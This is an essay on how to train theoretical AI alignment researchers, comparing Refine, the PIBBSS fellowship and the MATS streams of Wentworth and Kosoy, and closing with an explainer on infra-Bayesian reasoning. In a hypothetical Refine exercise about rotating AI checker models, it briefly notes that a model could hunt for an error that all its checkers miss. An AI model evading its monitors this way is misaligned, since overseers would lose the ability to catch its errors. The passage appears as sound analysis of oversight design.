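# Training theoretical alignment researchers: general research method or apprenticeship in one agenda

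## The two kinds of training and the programs that used them

AI alignment research studies how to build artificial intelligence systems that pursue the goals people intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train or probe an existing model and measure what happens. Theoretical alignment research, which many people call conceptual alignment research, relies mainly on arguments, definitions and proofs, and it often concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Agent foundations is the part of this theoretical work that studies idealized agents. A researcher in this area might ask what it means mathematically for a machine to have a goal, or when one learning system should trust another.

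One reason to work this way is that everyday words are too imprecise to settle questions such as whether a machine really "understands" something, or whether wanting things leads by default to seeking power. Will Petillo, in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, notes that anybody can join a discussion in these terms, but that their looseness also makes the questions intractable. Theorists look for definitions precise enough to support proofs. The organizers of the theory track at MATS, a mentorship program based in Berkeley, also assume that more experiments of today's kind will not settle some of the hardest questions about agency, optimization and trust, and that mathematical and philosophical foundations will matter a great deal once AI systems are much more capable.

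In one exercise from late 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked trainees, in groups of two or three, to spend about ten minutes writing a mathematical definition of an agent's boundary, roughly the line between the agent and everything else. They then picked one group's definition, tried to sharpen it or find outright mistakes in it, and asked what would go wrong if somebody relied on it. According to *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a day-by-day account by a participant named Rohan, nobody thought they had found the right definition. Later that week the trainees had to state a conjecture about such a concept and prove it. Many never got that far. Wentworth commented afterwards that they had made an intuitive idea precise without claiming that anything followed from it.

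A doctoral student in number theory inherits textbooks, a degree structure and a set of agreed problems, but theoretical alignment has little of this. MATS wants theorists who can tolerate problems where "the right formalization is itself part of the work", and its theory projects in autumn 2026 range over trust between learning systems, explanations of how neural networks compute, groups of agents that threaten or merge with one another, and the moral status of AI. People who disagree this much about which question to ask are unlikely to write a common textbook. Much of the existing teaching material covers a single line of work, and some of it is a by-product of the training programs. *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* (2024) are recordings of talks that Vanessa Kosoy gave to her MATS trainees, and she says they omit notable parts of her theory.

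The community is also small. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people, the third in its series. In 2022 a newcomer who started alone usually knew nobody to ask, and even established researchers got little feedback on work they posted to the field's public forum.

Short programs fill this gap. For about three months, they give a newcomer a stipend, colleagues, and somebody experienced who will read a draft. In *MATS Models* (2022), which describes how he was training people that summer, Wentworth estimates that producing researchers with skills like his own would take more like a year. Because the programs are so short, how they use the time matters, and their designers disagree about how to use it.

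### What separates the two kinds

An agenda is a research direction with its own framing of the problem, tools and list of open questions. A program can teach people to find, test and drop directions for themselves, or it can have them work within an existing agenda. The two kinds of training differ in who chooses the problem, what the mentor knows and what counts as success.

In a pluralist program, the trainee chooses the problem and may abandon it for another within weeks. The mentor is a generalist who can see merits and flaws in almost any approach and does not supervise work on their own agenda. The program succeeds if the trainee leaves with a direction that experienced researchers find worth pursuing, or at least the ability to find one.

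In an agenda-bound program, the mentor chooses the problem, at least at first, from the open questions of one framework. The mentor knows that framework better than almost anyone and often invented it. Success is a result that others who use the framework can build on, such as a proof or a definition that closes a known gap. The program resembles a doctorate under a supervisor with a strong line of research, but lasts only a few months.

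The three answers need not all fit the same kind of training. A mentor with a strong agenda can still let trainees pick their own problems, and two of the four programs below mix the two kinds in this way.

### Four programs on the scale

Refine was at the pluralist end. Adam Shimi ran it at Conjecture, an alignment company, and was the generalist mentor to five participants, who generated their own ideas and brought them to him for criticism. It ran once, and the AI Alignment Forum's reference page *Refine*, last updated in November 2025, describes it in the past tense.

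The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) falls between the two kinds of training, closer to Refine. It aimed to recruit people who already knew another field that studies complex behavior, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics or philosophy of science. PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems* (2022) announced that each fellow would work under an experienced alignment researcher on a project where the fellow's field meets AI safety. The mentors had their own research interests, but the cohort did not follow a single framework.

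The PIBBSS organizers used a correspondingly broad definition of success. In December 2022, they judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research programs and that 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. They also counted lasting collaborations and the mentors' sense that their time was well spent. The organizers were assessing their own program three months after it ended, and they said it was too early to tell who would stay. They were particularly unhappy that the fellows had produced too little that outsiders could read. The fellowship continued, and by 2024 PIBBSS was taking more senior fellows and crediting them with more finished research.

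MATS covers many research agendas. It started as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative called SERI MATS, with MATS standing for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. It consists of streams, each led by one mentor or a small team. In its winter 2022 call, SERI MATS promised a separate stream for each research agenda and one to two hours of a mentor's time a week. Mentors would choose the scholars' initial directions, and the organizers expected scholars to develop independent ones as the program went on. Applicants could also propose projects unconnected to any mentor, but the bar for these was higher. By August 2026 MATS had trained over 630 researchers, most of whom did not do theory. In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of the scholars' final presentations were on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks.

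Kosoy's stream is the clearest case of training in one agenda, her learning-theoretic agenda, which is an attempt at a mathematical theory of rational agents with limited computing power. Infra-Bayesianism, the best-known part of that agenda, is a theory she developed with Alexander Appel for analyzing learning agents when one cannot assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses (AXRP podcast, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, 2022). On the recruiting page, *Agent Foundations*, MATS asks for people who have already proved difficult original theorems and who know the theory of computation, probability, topology and functional analysis. Applicants solve set mathematical problems. Trainees have a weekly one-hour group call, a shared chat workspace and detailed comments on their drafts. The page also links to a critical review of infra-Bayesianism, so trainees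 can read the objections before they arrive.

Ali Cataltepe, a scholar in the cohort covered by MATS's *Winter 2024*, wrote a paper with Kosoy that shows the kind of problem the stream works on. It concerns automata, simple abstract machines that move between states. Existing algorithms for learning these machines slow down as the number of states grows, and that number can be enormous even when the machine has a short description. Cataltepe and Kosoy construct a language for building automata out of parts, so that complexity depends on the length of the description, and prove conditions under which the resulting programs run in reasonable time. The question was very likely Kosoy's, since she had posted a piece titled "Compositional language for hypotheses about computations" in March 2023, according to the index in LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*.

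Wentworth's stream is harder to classify. He has an agenda, natural abstractions, the hypothesis that many different minds converge on the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. But Rohan's account lists 24 workshops over six weeks, and none of them was a lesson in that hypothesis. Trainees practiced designing experiments, writing clearly and turning intuitions into definitions, and in the last week they drew up their own plans for Wentworth to criticize. He did hope that one exercise, in which people list alignment strategies and then break them, would lead trainees more quickly to the subproblems he considers central. The stream looks agenda-bound if judged by what the mentor knows, but it leans toward general training if judged by who chooses the problem.

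| Program | Dates | Length | Size | Mentor | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | August–October 2022 | 3 months | 5 | Adam Shimi, as a generalist | Pluralist |
| PIBBSS fellowship | Mid-June to early September 2022, and later years | 12 weeks, after a 6-week reading group | 20 | 14 alignment researchers | Mixed, nearer pluralist |
| Wentworth's MATS stream | June–September 2022, and later cohorts | 4 weeks' part-time reading, 2-week trial project, 8 weeks in Berkeley | Not stated; about 15 people in one exercise | John Wentworth | Mixed |
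| Kosoy's MATS stream | November 2022–February 2023, and winter 2023–24 | 6 weeks part-time online, 8 weeks in Berkeley | Not stated | Vanessa Kosoy | Agenda-bound |

The dates for Refine and the two MATS streams are the ones their organizers announced beforehand. SERI MATS gave Wentworth's summer schedule in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, but he later recalled the training phase as three weeks, so the plan may have changed slightly. SERI MATS listed him again as a mentor for summer 2023. The figure of 15 is approximate, since it may include scholars from other streams or leave out some of his own.

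These programs are hard to compare because they admitted different people. Kosoy wanted practiced mathematicians. PIBBSS wanted graduate-level researchers from other disciplines, and its organizers found that fellows with little research experience had a harder time. Of Refine's five participants, two knew the alignment field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own and one was fairly new to it. Selectivity varied widely even within MATS, where individual mentors accepted from 2.6% to 33% of their applicants in the winter of 2023–24. If Kosoy's trainees go on to prove more theorems than Shimi's, it will most likely be because they could already prove theorems when they arrived.

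### What it means for a trainee to last

All of these programs hope that the people they train will still be useful years later. "Still useful" can mean at least three things, and how we judge a program can depend on which meaning we use.

The loosest standard is the safety test, which former trainees pass if they still work on AI safety in any capacity. They pass the theory test if they still do theoretical alignment work. They pass the direction test if they have a research direction of their own that other people have taken up. I count a collaborator, a successor or a paper that builds on the direction as evidence of this, but not a polite comment under a post.

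 Evidence of uptake can be modest in a field this small, but somebody else has to have spent real time on the idea.

In an invented case, a mathematics graduate named Ines spends three months in a theory program and writes two posts proposing a new definition of a goal-directed system. A few people praise them. Her stipend ends, a grant application fails, and she takes a job at an AI company testing models for deceptive behavior. Four years later she is still there and good at it. Ines passes the safety test, and any survey of alumni careers would count her as a success. She fails the theory test because she has not worked on a definition or a proof since the program. She also fails the direction test because nobody, including Ines, has done anything more with her two posts.

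Her career may well be worth more to the world than the one the program had in mind for her, but it isn't evidence that the program can produce theorists. The same caution applies to the best-known statistic in this area. MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 are working on AI safety or security, and names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute among their employers. MATS applied the safety test to its own alumni across every stream, so the figure cannot show whether the minority who came to do theory are still doing it.

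The theory test is the fairest of the three for comparing the two kinds of training, and "durable researcher" here means a former trainee who passes it. The direction test favors pluralist programs, which set out to produce people with directions of their own. A trainee of Kosoy's who spends five years settling open questions in the learning-theoretic agenda has done exactly what the stream trained her to do, but she might still fail the direction test. Ignoring that test would be unfair to Refine, though, because its purpose was to add new directions to the field. All of these rates are fragile because the groups are small. In a group of five, one person taking a different job changes any of them by 20 percentage points.

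## The case for teaching people to find their own directions

In July 2022, shortly before Refine opened, Adam Shimi published his reasons for running it. His essay, Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), mixes the argument with practical details, and he had made part of the case three months earlier. In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. None of the current approaches to alignment looks sufficient to solve the problem.
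2. People usually solve hard scientific problems by combining many partial and partly wrong attempts, made from different angles.
3. Almost all the training on offer puts newcomers under researchers who already have an agenda, and the newcomers come away seeing the problem as their mentors do.
4. People who avoid this by starting alone get no feedback, so they lose motivation or drift away from the real problem.

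If all of this is right, the field needs different approaches but keeps adding people to the ones it already has. The remedy would be a program that gives newcomers plenty of criticism without assigning them an agenda. Each step of this argument is at least plausible, but Shimi had better evidence for some than for others.

### Why a field might need more angles

In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022) found a worry and a benefit in each of seven lines of research. He was unsure whether Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis was true, but he thought it gave people a better way to think about how easily a machine could get human values slightly wrong. He feared that Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism left out the problem of working out what humans value, and that its generality made it hard to share, but he expected its mathematics to lead to progress. The Alignment Research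 Center, a small theory group, had posed the problem of getting an AI to report what it actually knows. Shimi disagreed with how the group stated the problem and with every proposed solution, but he credited the group with a lot of useful discussion.

He did not think any of these approaches was likely to succeed, but he wanted more work on all of them. So he thinks a field with only agenda-bound programs would be missing something, not that those programs waste their trainees' time. Someone who believes one of the agendas is on course to succeed will reject this and want more people working on that agenda.

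Shimi took the phrase "productive mistakes" from the mathematician Goro Shimura's description of his friend Yutaka Taniyama. Together they formulated the conjecture that Andrew Wiles later proved on his way to Fermat's last theorem. Shimura said that Taniyama had a gift for "making many mistakes, mostly in the right direction", which he had tried in vain to imitate. Shimi thinks most scientific progress looks like this. Copernicus's sun-centered system at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Chemists worked out the formulas of basic molecules by combining several approaches, each incomplete. Einstein and Poincaré both tried to unify mechanics and electromagnetism, and by Shimi's account Einstein was the weaker mathematician but better at seeing what the known physics already implied.

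Shimi concludes from this that training a researcher with a new angle may add more than training a cleverer one with an old angle, because any one angle on a problem tends to yield less the longer people work at it. He thinks nobody is good at finding every kind of evidence, so people in alignment miss the point when they ask, as they sometimes do, which researcher they would most like to have ten copies of.

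The obvious worry is hindsight bias. Scientific American's *The Right Way to Get It Wrong* also describes errors that led to breakthroughs as productive mistakes, but notes that most errors are quickly forgotten. We remember Copernicus because his idea succeeded, and have forgotten most of the odd astronomical ideas that failed. Shimi accepts this, and expects most of the strange analogies people try to be garbage. If so, the field needs a great many attempts and someone who can tell early which ones to abandon.

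I think his examples leave a larger gap in the argument, because Copernicus, Taniyama and Einstein had all mastered the theories they went on to replace or extend. They are decent evidence that a field benefits when its experts see things differently, but much weaker evidence that beginners can offer a useful new perspective after three months.

### What mentors pass on

Shimi calls the assumptions a trainee absorbs from a mentor "ontological commitments". They concern what the problem is, which makes them harder to notice than opinions about how to solve it. A student who spends her first months with Kosoy will probably come to see alignment as a question about what one can prove about learning agents. With Wentworth, she might see it as a question about which concepts a mind forms. Either is a reasonable place to start, but she may then find it harder to take seriously the idea that the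 main danger comes from competition among many companies and their systems rather than from any single machine.

Shimi gave no example of a trainee to whom this had happened, so in his essay it remains a plausible guess about how people learn. He still applied it widely. He called the MATS approach an "accelerated PhD", and said the same of the most recent edition of AI Safety Camp, a program of team research projects that he had helped with. He thought even AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, was strongly influenced by the assumptions of Richard Ngo, the researcher behind it.

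Shimi also thought that the field was asking newcomers for the wrong preparation. He argued that they didn't have to read all the previous work on alignment, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning, as many candidates believed. The field had "more breadth than depth", he wrote, so a few key ideas mattered more than complete reading, and much good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy. This seems to conflict with Kosoy's demand for people who have already proved difficult theorems, though they could both be right about the kind of work they had in mind.

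The claim that people working alone get no feedback is easier to accept, given how little even established researchers got. An ordinary mentor would solve that problem, but Shimi wanted people to get feedback without committing to a mentor's agenda, which is why much of his plan depended on a generalist mentor. A generalist would also need less time from experienced conceptual researchers, who were scarce.

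### How Refine worked

Shimi modeled Refine on startup incubators such as Y Combinator, which advise and fund new companies. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for the first cohort. Participants received a stipend, travel and housing, and worked first in France, then at Conjecture's offices in London.

When choosing people, Shimi looked first for those who were "relentlessly resourceful", a phrase the investor Paul Graham uses to describe good startup founders. He looked next for access to unusual ideas and ways of seeing, and third for an understanding of the alignment problem. He assumed that anyone who bothered to apply would have the minimum understanding needed.

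Before the program began, the group read five posts by researchers with very different views of the problem, including Wentworth. The plan then set aside two weeks for background. The first covered the history and philosophy of science, including productive mistakes and pluralism, the view that a field should pursue several approaches at once. The second covered the epistemology of alignment, or how anyone could learn about systems that do not exist yet. Shimi wanted to steer people toward the core questions while leaving them room to invent.

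The remaining ten weeks were for the participants' own ideas. In the July Conjecture post, Shimi described a loop:

1. The participant comes up with an idea and explores it.
2. Participant and mentor discuss what the idea assumes, what is interesting about it even if it is wrong, and where it fails.
3. They decide whether the idea is open or closed. They close it if it is irrelevant, if it can wait, or if they see no clear way to improve or extend it.
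4. If the idea is closed, the participant writes it up and starts again with a new direction. If it is open, the participant goes back to the beginning with the questions that the discussion raised.

Suppose a participant named Marek used to work in accounting. Companies often have to change their auditors every few years, because an auditor who stays too long gets too comfortable with the client. Marek proposes doing the same with AI. When one model checks another's work, engineers would replace the checker regularly, before the other model learns what the checker tends to miss.

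In the discussion, Shimi would ask what this assumes. It assumes that a model learns its checker's weaknesses slowly, and that a new checker has different weaknesses. The second assumption looks shaky, because companies often train their models on much the same data. But Marek has raised an interesting possibility, that a checker could get less reliable over time even if nobody changes it. They leave the idea open, and Marek goes away with the more precise question of when two checkers have different blind spots.

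A week later, Marek defines two checkers as independent if the chance that both miss an error equals the product of their separate chances of missing it. If each misses 10% of errors, independent checkers will both miss only 1%, while checkers with identical blind spots will both miss the full 10%. Marek suggests measuring how often both checkers in a pair miss the same error and using only pairs close to 1%.

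His percentages describe accidental errors. A model trying to get something past its checkers can search for an error that both miss, and one shared blind spot might be enough. He can learn very little about that case from a low average. Neither of them sees a way to fix this by rotating checkers, so they drop the idea. Marek writes a post explaining why rotation may help for a while and why average miss rates are the wrong thing to measure. Then he starts on something else, perhaps how to search for the blind spots that two checkers share.

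This is what Shimi meant by a productive mistake. The proposal failed, but anyone else who thinks of it can now read why, and the objection applies to many other schemes. Finding the objection didn't require an expert in AI oversight, though an expert might have found it in five minutes. Engineers have known for decades that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and a generalist who hadn't read that work could let Marek spend two weeks rediscovering it.

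Some of the real output looks like the product of such a loop. Paul Bricman's *Hypothesis Subspace* is what he called a living collection of the alignment proposals he was exploring at Refine. Judging by their titles, the early posts are separate proposals, including one for tying an AI's internal representations to human ones, and later posts turn to the more general question of the stability of systems that optimize each other. In August he published a post on testing proposals against a set of risk scenarios, according to the AI Alignment Forum's list.

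The program had deadlines for this sort of writing. In *Refine's Second Blog Post Day*, from August 2022, Shimi reported fewer posts than on the first such day, although those who published nothing had still found interesting work to do while trying. A month later, in *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week*, adamShimi (2022) wrote that participants were still focused on generating ideas, and that in October, the last of the program's three months, they would work much more on making those ideas legible so that strangers could assess them.

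At the end, five established researchers were to judge the work: Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth. Each agreed to look at the output of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. These are sensible people to ask, but if mentors' commitments shape how their students see the problem, the judges' own commitments presumably shape how they see a strange new idea.

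Refine also had commitments of its own. Shimi later said that, besides giving feedback, he had mostly discussed two of his own ideas. One was "unbounded atomic optimization", his account of what makes alignment hard. The other was "epistemological vigilance", his term for checking whether the assumptions behind ordinary scientific methods still hold for alignment. Unlike Kosoy's stream, Shimi did not ask anyone to extend a theory of his. But participants who spend three months learning one mentor's account of why the problem is hard are still influenced by that mentor, and at best Refine's commitments were broader and left them more room.

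### None out of five

Shimi published his assessment in November 2022, a few weeks after the program ended. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) restates the goal as creating conceptual researchers with their own radically different agendas, comparable to Wentworth or Kosoy. By that standard, he scored the program 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still building a research bet. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (work that helps the field grow, such as running programs or recruiting). The last felt they needed to learn more before working directly on alignment.

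He was pleased with much else. The participants had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, about five each, and he found some of them exciting. They had also met many researchers and become more productive. In the leaving survey, all five said that they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Their answers are limited evidence, because they had just been paid and housed for three months and were likely to be kind to the person who ran the program.

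The outside researchers' opinions would be stronger evidence. Several told Shimi that participants had a deep model of the alignment problem by the end. He said there had been negative feedback too, and that some participants had already been working in alignment, so the program can't account for all of their understanding. Understanding the problem is also easier than producing research that excites the judges.

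Shimi set a very high target for Refine and checked for success almost at once, and 0 out of 5 participants met it. The program had about a quarter of the time that Wentworth thought such training would take. The group was also tiny. If each participant had a one-in-ten chance of success, which would be remarkable for a goal like this, a cohort of five would still produce no successes 59% of the time. With a three-in-ten chance, that would happen about one time in six. The result does rule out the hope that most of a well-chosen group will leave such a program with a new agenda, but it doesn't show whether the method works occasionally or never.

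It also can't show that apprenticeship does better, because no program tied to one agenda scored its trainees by this standard. Those trainees would probably have done about as badly.

Shimi attributed the result to three ways in which he had not designed the program to meet its goal. First, he had advertised on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists, overlapping communities that already took AI risk seriously. This produced a rather uniform set of applicants, unlikely to include a linguist or a sociologist. Second, he had not selected strictly enough for four traits: wanting to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible, coping with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generating one's own ideas, and being able to make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these, but all of them needed to improve on at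 least one. Third, the program had too few structured exercises. He now wanted people to start by finding as many flaws as possible in models of alignment, and to take "a sweeping tour of the state of the art".

Each of these is plausible, but nobody can separate their effects in a single group of five. They also work against each other. Advertising to linguists and sociologists would bring in people with stranger ideas, but fewer of them would already want to spend the next few years on conceptual alignment without a secure income. Selecting more strongly for that commitment would favor the communities where Shimi had already been advertising.

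The call for more structure was a significant concession, because it would have moved Refine some way toward the programs that Shimi had set out to avoid, although participants would still have chosen their own problems. In July, Shimi had told candidates that they didn't need to know the whole literature. By November, he thought that a broad survey of existing work was a necessary first step for producing worthwhile research quickly. He had spent much of his time as a mentor translating participants' ideas into a form relevant to alignment, and had found that a better grounding would have saved most of that effort. The hole-poking also resembles Wentworth's exercise in breaking alignment strategies.

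Shimi came to doubt the goal of creating new researchers and new directions. He argued that it leaves the hard part, finding out what needs to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation. This might be sensible if there were plenty of time, or if you had no ideas of your own. But in April he had put the deadline at 5 to 15 years, and he had a plan, the work of the epistemology team he led at Conjecture.

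This doubt is a stronger objection to pluralist training than to apprenticeship. Mentors with an agenda have at least a guess about what needs to be done, and their trainees help carry it out. But the doubt isn't evidence that any of those guesses is correct. Shimi started from the view that no current approach looked sufficient, and he didn't retract it.

Refine had no second cohort. Shimi gave three reasons in the November Conjecture post. Aiming Refine properly at its target would take more effort, SERI MATS was training conceptual researchers well and seemed open to some of his ideas, and he thought his own research was more neglected than field-building, at which he said he was doing a worse job than almost any field-builder he knew. Two of these reasons concern the best use of Shimi's time, and would apply even if the method were sound. He also noted that MATS and PIBBSS were now partly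 closing the gap Refine had filled, though he least expected MATS to provide outreach to people with very different backgrounds.

### Recruiting people who already think differently

PIBBSS was already trying to bring more variety to alignment research. Shimi knew the fellowship well, having written the LessWrong post that introduced it in December 2021. Refine encouraged its participants to come up with unusual ideas during the program, while PIBBSS looked for people who already thought differently because they had spent years studying brains, ecosystems or economies.

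The organizers call this "the PIBBSS bet". Other disciplines already understand a good deal about intelligent and complex behavior, and the organizers hoped to use that knowledge to better ground thinking about advanced AI. They called familiarity with many kinds of intelligent systems "an underserved epistemic resource" and thought it could suggest new research, help people assess existing research, and even change how people describe the risk. They also said they were skeptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it" and wanted a specific reason to expect each combination of fields to yield something. Fellows had to watch for where a comparison, such as one between a brain and a machine, stops holding.

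For its 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS received 121 applications, gave work tasks to about 60 people, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20. Six of the fellows had almost no previous exposure to AI risk, ten knew of the subject but had not taken part in technical discussions about it, and only four had. Most of Refine's participants, by contrast, had already thought hard about alignment. The PIBBSS projects included work on how brains shape their own rewards and on how well humans would resist manipulation by future AI systems.

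Some combinations of field and topic worked much better than others. Slightly over half of the projects dealt with agent foundations, complex systems or digital minds, and the organizers judged that about half of these gained real momentum. They observed that philosophers and physicists often already had the vocabulary for these areas, since decision theory and information theory address similar questions. Projects on the foundations of aligning present-day machine learning systems were less successful. An evolutionary biologist trying to explain something about neural networks has to work out which features of evolution correspond to which features of training, and nobody has a good account of those correspondences. The projects that succeeded in this area tended to come from fellows who already knew some machine learning.

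That pattern comes from a single cohort whose organizers did the judging, so it may not be real. If it is, outsiders contributed most easily where their home field was already close to alignment, which is somewhat disappointing for a program meant to bring in distant perspectives.

Shimi saw the same limit in recruiting. He wrote that PIBBSS had assembled a more diverse cohort than other programs but still had trouble recruiting from the fields most different from alignment, such as the social sciences. PIBBSS's original call had invited researchers from linguistics, sociology, political economy, legal theory and media studies, among other fields. By the organizers' breakdown, the 20 fellows included about five philosophers, four people from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three biologists and a chemist. The only social scientists were two economists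 and one computational social scientist. Asking for linguists and sociologists by name, which Refine had not done, was not enough to recruit them. The organizers admitted that they had underperformed here and called it a missed opportunity.

PIBBSS also kept the mentors, so Shimi's worry about inherited assumptions should apply to its fellows as much as to anyone at MATS. A fellow with a doctorate in another field might be harder to mold, though, and fellows also influenced their mentors. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, six said the fellowship had been a better use of their time than the alternative, and two said it had been about as good. One of the main benefits they reported was developing their own thinking through the fellow's perspective. The organizers later considered running part of the program without mentors. They thought this would be hard to do well, but attractive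 because mentors were so scarce. That scarcity had also been one of Shimi's reasons for using a generalist.

The PIBBSS fellows were also slower to publish than Refine's participants. The PIBBSS organizers suspected that academic careers were part of the reason, since some fellows aimed for papers and held back from posting rough ideas. People with established careers elsewhere bring their knowledge to a program, but they also have other obligations.

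Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), he described much of what it supports as "blue sky" research. He thought some of it had a low chance of success but might be critical if alignment turned out to be much harder than he expected. He estimated that the technical research MATS supported was about half basic and half applied. Kidd's case for variety is more modest than Shimi's, because he saw new directions as a safeguard in case the main plan was wrong, whereas Shimi thought the field would probably fail without them.

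## The case for apprenticeship in one agenda

Copernicus, Taniyama and Einstein had all mastered the fields they changed, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that innovation normally happens this way. In 1959 he gave a lecture, *The Essential Tension*, at a Utah conference on identifying creative scientists. Participants tended to equate creativity with divergent thinking, the readiness to drop familiar solutions and try new directions. Kuhn agreed that scientists need open minds, but he argued that they need convergent thinking just as much, by which he meant long, disciplined work within a body of ideas that they mostly leave unquestioned.

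Kuhn observed that physics students work through textbooks for years, solve problems that closely resemble ones they have already seen solved, and rarely read rejected theories. He thought this education was rigid but had gone along with very rapid discovery. He argued that someone who knows exactly what a theory predicts can tell when observations contradict it, and that most new theories in mature sciences grow out of problems found in old ones. In optics before Newton, by contrast, several schools disagreed about what light was, and each writer more or less had to start again from the foundations. Many of these writers were very able, but they made little collective progress.

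If Kuhn is right, Refine had the order wrong. A newcomer should first learn one framework well enough to find out where it fails, and a new direction might come from that years later.

Kuhn was describing what becomes possible once a field agrees on its foundations, not advising students in 1650 to pick one school of optics and stay with it. Theoretical alignment today looks much more like optics before Newton than like physics after him, and each agenda looks like one of the competing schools. A supporter of apprenticeship can reply that some agendas rest on mature subjects. People disagree about whether Vanessa Kosoy has the right framing of alignment, but her trainees work with probability and learning theory, where people agree about what counts as a proof. Kuhn's argument therefore gives more support to her stream than to an apprenticeship in a framework made mostly of informal concepts.

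### What a mentor with an agenda can offer

Most obviously, such a mentor can offer a problem of the right size. A newcomer usually can't tell a question that will take two months from one that will take twenty years, and somebody who built the framework often can. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (February 2025), Kosoy planned to have participants choose from a list of projects she would supply. Typically, they would take an idea she had only sketched, explain it more rigorously, and perhaps prove the first few results that further work would need. She described many directions in the agenda as "shovel-ready" and thought the main shortage was of researchers.

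The mentor can also check the trainee's work. Shimi could tell a participant at Refine that an idea seemed irrelevant to alignment, but it takes a specialist to notice a false lemma. Checking matters more in theory than in experimental work, because nothing crashes when a definition is subtly wrong, and a trainee could build on the mistake for a month.

Judgment is harder to pass on in writing. Researchers have to decide which definition to try next, which assumption they can safely drop, and when to give up. Someone can learn much of this by watching an experienced person make these decisions on a problem the learner is also stuck on. MATS calls this judgment "taste", one of three qualities the program tries to select for and develop. The others are depth, a thorough understanding of one specialist field, and breadth, which includes familiarity with alignment organizations and agendas and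 a large toolbox of theorems and knowledge from different subfields.

Finally, an apprentice joins people who share a vocabulary. Brittany Gelb, who wrote an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, thanks Kosoy and two others for comments on a draft. Most theorists with a new framework would struggle to find even one reader who could follow the details.

MATS also has an answer to Shimi's worry that apprenticeship makes the field uniform. It chooses mentors to form a "diverse portfolio of research bets", and one of its criteria is whether an agenda could shift the field if current approaches fail. Each trainee specializes, and the variety comes from having many mentors. This is a strong reply, but it works only if the mentors together cover the directions worth exploring. MATS itself worried that, with about 60 scholars in a field of about 500 technical researchers, it could steer the whole field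 by accident.

There is little evidence that MATS develops breadth, depth and taste. In the winter of 2023–24, scholars rated their own improvement over the program on a ten-point scale, reporting average gains of 1.9 points in breadth, 1.5 in depth and 1.4 in taste. If apprenticeship mainly produced depth, depth should have improved most. But these are self-ratings, mostly from scholars in experimental streams, and people may find it easier to notice that they have heard of more agendas than that their judgment has improved. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the program for 38% of scholars, which is further indirect evidence that the mentor matters.

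Mentors have their own reason to prefer apprentices, who can make up for some of the time they take by helping with the mentor's projects. Nearly all the mentors in that cohort said that an extra scholar would take time from their own projects, and many named progress on those projects as a benefit of mentoring. In an earlier post, *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship*, Kosoy offered newcomers about four hours a week, mostly remotely, and said that people who collaborated on problems in her own program might get much more.

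### A coin with an uncertain bias

An apprentice of Kosoy's has to learn a new way to represent uncertainty before she can work on any of these problems. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is known only to be between 0.3 and 0.6, and she must choose between a sure payment of 4 and a bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails.

A Bayesian represents uncertainty with a single probability distribution, so she needs an average chance of heads. If she picks the middle of the range, 0.45, the bet is worth 4.5 to her and she takes it. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the whole range and values each option by its worst case. At the lowest chance of heads, 0.3, the bet is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent takes the 4.

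The range is a simple example of a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The philosopher Isaac Levi named these sets, and Peter Walley built a general theory of probability around them, according to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). Kosoy and Appel applied such sets to agents that learn by acting, and generalized them.

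If the coin's average chance really is 0.45, the infra-Bayesian agent has given up half a point for nothing. The case for the agent's choice depends on situations in which no single distribution describes the world well.

A Bayesian learner's predictions are guaranteed to come to match what happens if the true environment is among the hypotheses it started with, a condition called realizability. Without realizability, there is no such guarantee. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives the example of a learner who assumes that a sequence of coin flips comes from one coin with a fixed, unknown bias. The standard Bayesian estimate of the chance of heads is then (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). The learner's assumption is false if the sequence is really one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last.

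After seven flips, the learner has seen five heads and gives heads a chance of 6/9, or about 67%. The next eight flips are all tails, after which it favors tails by about 65% to 35%. The next sixteen are all heads. However long this continues, the learner ends each run favoring the side that is about to stop coming up, and it stays wrong for longer each time.

One can add this pattern to the list of hypotheses, but the real world will always contain others. An agent can't hold a perfect model of something more complex than itself, and the real world includes the agent, as well as other agents that may be modeling it. In a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, Kosoy described Bayesian agents as having a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, since every hypothesis they can work with is simple.

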